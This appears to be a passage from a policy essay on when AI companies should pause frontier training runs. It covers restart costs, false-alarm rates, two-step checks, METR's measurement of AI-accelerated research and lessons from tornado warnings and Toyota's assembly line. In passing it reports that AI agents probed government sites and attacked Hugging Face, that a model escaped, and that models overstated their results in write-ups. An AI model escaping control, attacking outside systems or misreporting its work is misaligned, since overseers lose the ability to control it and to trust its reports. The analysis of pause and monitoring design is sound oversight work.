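Holding back one model is usually the cheapest of the four and the easiest to reverse, because staff only need their access back. Delaying a run comes next. Stopping the same run midway costs more, mainly because the company has less time to prepare, which it can't avoid when an incident forces the stop, as one did at OpenAI in September.

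A total stop costs much more than several partial ones combined, because there is no other work for the chips and staff to move to. A company might still choose a total stop if it could not tell which of its systems were safe.

### Why a small restart cost still matters

Restart costs affect when managers stop, as well as how much they lose by stopping. Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) models a firm that can shut down and later reopen at a cost. In his main example, running the firm costs 1 a year, its selling price moves by about 10% in a typical year, and the discount rate is 2.5%. If stopping and restarting were free, the firm would run only when the price was above 1. With a restart cost of 4, it keeps running at a loss until the price falls to 0.77, then stays shut until the price rises to 1.47.

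Even with a small restart cost of 0.1, about five weeks of running costs, the same calculation gives 0.91 and 1.10, so the firm accepts a loss of 9% before it stops.

The price in Dixit's model corresponds to how favourable continuing looks to an AI company. If restarting is expensive, managers will tolerate danger that would otherwise make them stop, even if they judge it correctly. Under the proposal for early pauses, managers would act on weak evidence, so it works better in a company that has already made restarting cheap. Dixit's result also implies that managers should be slow to resume once they have stopped, though pressure from rivals may outweigh this.

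### What a date and a written condition remove

Setting a restart date reduces the disruption from surprise and uncertainty. Teams can reschedule their cluster time, managers can assign the chips to a safety project of the right length, and sales staff can tell customers when to expect the next model. People are also less likely to leave over a six-week delay than over an indefinite one. A restart date doesn't keep a run from going stale or the company from losing ground to rivals.

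A written condition for ending the pause also saves the time managers would otherwise spend deciding whether they may restart. For example, if the condition is that an outside team must fail to copy the model weights in a two-week trial, security staff know what to work on and training staff can get ready while the trial runs. Staff can't prepare this way if the condition is only that leaders feel confident.

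The end date of a pause works best as a review date, with a known extension if the company hasn't met the condition for restarting. Anthropic's delay partly fits this pattern because the company can extend it past January. But Anthropic hasn't published what progress would be enough to end the delay, so its staff can plan for January without knowing how likely the delay is to end then.

If a company paused because it was worried about runaway research, making the restart smoother has one drawback. Researchers who know the restart date can save up ideas and run them all at once, and the company may then move faster than it did before the pause. That recovers some of the lost time but also brings back the acceleration the company was worried about, so the written condition for restarting should limit how quickly work returns to full speed.

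## False alarms and how often a company can afford to stop

A company that pauses on ambiguous signs will sometimes pause when there is no real danger, and each stop and restart costs money. How often it can afford this depends on how rare real dangers are and how well its tests distinguish them from harmless surprises.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs 50 safety checks a year and one in 50 concerns a real danger. Its test catches 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. In an average year, the test gives 0.9 alarms for the one real danger and 4.9 for the 49 harmless cases, a total of 5.8. If the company pauses for two weeks after each alarm, it spends 11.6 weeks a year paused, 9.8 of them because of false alarms.

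A test that is right 90% of the time sounds as if 90% of its alarms should be true. In fact only about 16% are, because harmless cases are so much more common than dangerous ones. The share of alarms that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

where p is the chance that a case is dangerous, s the share of dangers the test catches and f the share of harmless cases on which it misfires. If one case in ten were dangerous, half of the alarms would be real. If one in 500 were, fewer than 2% would be.

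The company can also choose how strong a sign must be to count as an alarm, but unless the test improves, fewer false alarms mean more missed dangers. Suppose the test gives each case a score, and the scores of harmless and dangerous cases follow bell curves of the same width. If the company raises the threshold until only 1% of harmless cases set off an alarm, the test catches 59% of the dangers instead of 90%. If it lowers the threshold to catch 99%, then 41% of harmless cases set off an alarm, which means about 20 false alarms and 40 wasted weeks a year.

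With the original test, the company gives up 11.6 weeks of research a year to stop 0.9 dangers, so the pauses are worthwhile if a missed danger does at least as much harm as losing 13 weeks of research. A company that counts only a fifth of the harm as its own would pause only if the total harm were equivalent to losing about 64 weeks. Both thresholds are low for a danger like a stolen model or a runaway research loop. But if its rivals never paused, the company would lose 11.6 weeks to them every year, which is nearly all of a three-month lead. One company may therefore be unable to keep pausing even if the pauses are well worth the lost research for the world as a whole.

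### A second, slower check

After an alarm, the company can stop for two days, run a slower check, and extend the pause to two weeks only if that check also gives a warning. Suppose the second check is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| | Long pause after one alarm | Long pause only after two |
|---|---|---|
| Long pauses a year | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Share that are for a real danger | 16% | 62% |
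| Weeks stopped a year, with the two-day stops | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| Real dangers missed | One in ten years | One in about five years |
| What a miss must cost for the pauses to pay | 13 weeks of research | 5 weeks of research |

The second check saves more than seven weeks a year but nearly doubles the number of missed dangers. It is worth using only if a missed danger does less harm than losing about 82 weeks of research. A company that fears greater harm can make the second check more cautious. If the check catches 99% of real dangers and wrongly flags 41% of harmless cases, the company stops for 7.4 weeks a year and misses one danger about every nine years, only slightly more often than with a single alarm.

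These gains shrink if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if both rely on the same benchmarks. If the second check cleared only half of the false alarms instead of nine-tenths, the company would still lose 6.3 weeks a year to them. The second check also has to be quick, and no quick check for runaway research exists yet.

### How clear the signs of acceleration are

The most thorough check so far took 11 weeks. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. A company that paused for 11 weeks after each of 5.8 alarms a year would need 64 weeks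 of pauses annually.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

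The main public measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

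The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent gains look too large, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A company could set an alarm to sound when a measurement like this shows at least a twofold speed-up. If we treat METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a 90% interval, with errors proportional to the true figure, the alarm would sound about 13% of the time when research was really going only 1.5 times as fast. It would stay silent about 19% of the time when research was going 2.5 times as fast. METR's 11 weeks of work therefore produced a slightly worse test than the one in the example.

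A twofold speedup matters because Anthropic's own policy uses that level. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy compares progress with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects soon, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Brinsa reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The version that METR read privately gave a central estimate just below two and described a speedup above two as plausible. Using figures in that version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

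In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thought it already had, and Anthropic has since agreed. So people with some of the best information available differed by up to four months about when the alarm should have sounded. At twice the old pace, four months brings as much progress as eight months used to.

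### A jump, a faster pace or a runaway loop

A company can also mistake a real but temporary jump in progress for the sustained acceleration it fears. A single big step between two models looks like faster progress for a few months, and then the effect fades. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that the jump with Claude Mythos Preview might be temporary in this way, because Anthropic may just have trained a larger model than usual.

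METR's data make a single jump less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out. A forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. A company that sees a single jump has one model to worry about, but if the pace itself has changed, its safety staff also have less time to study every later model.

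Even a lasting increase in the pace of progress need not cause further increases. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first link turned out much stronger than Davidson had thought. The second is less clear, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a shortage of chips could still slow them later. He therefore takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. METR measured the pace, but the company needs to know θ, the effect of ability on the pace, which was used earlier to describe the gap between rivals.

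Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the AI Futures Project, drew a more alarming conclusion from the same figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They now all expect that some time in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

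Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) gives a reason for doubt. Its researchers asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. The result is compatible with METR's, since a model that can't invent a method alone can still build and run experiments for someone who can. But it suggests that people still supply an essential part of the research, and a research loop that needs people is easier to stop. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, so a company shouldn't rely on its models' reports to judge how fast they are improving.

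### What staff can tell a company

Employees notice changes before benchmarks show them, but they are poor at judging how large the changes are. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated the speed-up from their best internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Cotra shows that the 12 and the twofold estimate need not conflict. If better methods normally supply half to two-thirds of progress and more computing supplies the rest, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double without faster growth in computing. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experimental computing contribute equally to finding new methods, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up, which brings her rough estimate to 10. The agreement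 with the poll could still be a coincidence. In April Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were making its staff four times as fast at everything they did.

Anthropic relied on its staff's judgement more formally in its February *Risk Report*. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to distinguish one strong model from another, so it based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 40% and at zero would therefore have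 given the same answer. In the earlier worked example, a pause could be worthwhile when the chance of danger was as low as 5%, so this survey could not have detected most of the cases that matter for an early pause.

Anthropic followed up with the five employees who chose a higher answer. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted the response as a no. METR had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

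Anthropic followed up only on the alarming answers, so this second check could turn a yes into a no but could not show whether any of the other 11 answers had been too relaxed. The two-step test in the table also rechecks only alarms, which saves time but misses more dangers. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests.

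### Whether people stop listening

False alarms may also weaken the response to the next alarm. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described laboratory experiments in which he warned volunteers to expect an electric shock and then cancelled the shock. The next warning frightened them less, as measured by bodily signs such as heart rate.

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

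Later surveys found weaker effects. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's share of false warnings did not predict whether its residents took shelter. People also thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), however, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Neither team found that people knew their own county's record. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) studied South Carolina residents after two hurricanes had led to evacuation orders but missed the area. Earlier false alarms had little influence on whether the residents evacuated the next time.

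Unlike these residents, the managers of an AI company would know the record exactly. Laboratory studies of people who work with alarms are a closer match. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) interrupted volunteers during a demanding task with alarms, of which a quarter, a half or three-quarters were true. Most volunteers' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were true.

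If managers behaved like this with the single test in the example, they would act on only 16% of its alarms and stop about 14% of real dangers. With two checks, they would act on 62% of alarms and stop about half of real dangers. The two-step system would stop fewer dangers if managers acted on every alarm, but it could stop more in practice because they would be more likely to believe it.

Managers may also respond better if the alarm comes with a probability. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes gave false warnings of ice. Making the false alarms slightly rarer had no significant effect on how often people followed the advice, but telling them the chance of frost improved their decisions. A manager who knows that an alarm has a 16% chance of being real, and why that is enough to justify a pause,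 has less reason to feel fooled when it turns out to be false.

### Stopping the line at Toyota

Toyota's factories stop far more often than any AI company does, and workers keep raising alarms. An assembly-line worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if the leader hasn't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. In a 1992 Harvard Business School case on Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that a typical worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line.

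The cord works as a two-step check. Pulling it causes almost no disruption, and within about a minute someone who can fix the fault comes to check. Most pulls point to a real problem, even if it's only a small one, such as a part that doesn't fit. Workers therefore see a reason for most alarms, which they wouldn't at a company where 84% of alarms are false.

A cord for stopping the line isn't enough if managers discourage workers from pulling it. In a 2010 episode about the joint factory that Toyota and General Motors ran in California, the radio programme *This American Life* reported that General Motors later installed similar cords in other plants, and that managers at some of those plants yelled at workers who pulled them.

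### Which pattern fits AI companies

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious monitoring alerts resembles Toyota's cord. If work restarts easily after a half-hour stop, a company could make 672 such stops in the time one two-week pause takes. It can then tolerate a very high rate of false alarms, if it can check each one quickly. Short stops suit cases where a model behaves strangely during a training run, because engineers can look at what it did.

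OpenAI's longer halts are closer to hurricane evacuations, since they disrupt many people and outsiders notice them. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company saying it expects to "hit pause" again, and counts two halts within three months. Telling people to expect more pauses probably helps, because staff can then treat the next one as part of the work instead of a sign that something has gone badly wrong, and the company doesn't have to defend each one as exceptional. But a company can sustain repeated two-week pauses only if most alarms don't lead to one.

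The record so far can't show whether long pauses lose credibility at AI companies, because the events behind OpenAI's halts were mostly real. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a model escaped in September. The closest to a possible false alarm was in August, when OpenAI restricted Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had Critical hacking abilities.

There is no sign yet that staff have stopped taking danger seriously. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem fixable, while others wanted training to stop. But OpenAI's half-hour rule responds to alerts from its monitoring system, and a worried researcher can't trigger it. If staff raise concerns and nothing happens, they may stop speaking up, and the company would lose a source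 of warnings that its tests can't replace. A monthly anonymous survey that asks staff for a percentage would cost little.

No one can establish in half an hour, or even two days, whether automated research is accelerating out of control, and an 11-week investigation would use up most of a company's lead if research stopped for the duration. The company therefore has to keep working during the investigation or bring in evaluators who follow the data all year and can answer sooner. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also by METR researchers, reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the check may become slower or less accurate as the company's need for it grows.

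Before adopting a measure, a company can apply it to its past models to find out how often it would have raised a false alarm. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives one such case from the spring, when Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend in METR's measure of task length but well within the margin of error. An alarm for any model above the trend would have sounded, but one that required a clear departure from it would not have.

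Scheduled stops avoid false alarms because they happen whether or not an alarm goes off. If Anthropic trained four frontier models a year and each made researchers twice as fast, its 14-day waits would set capability research back by about four weeks a year. That is less than half the 9.8 weeks that the single test loses to false alarms. Apart from slowing research, the waits help only if someone uses them to examine the model.
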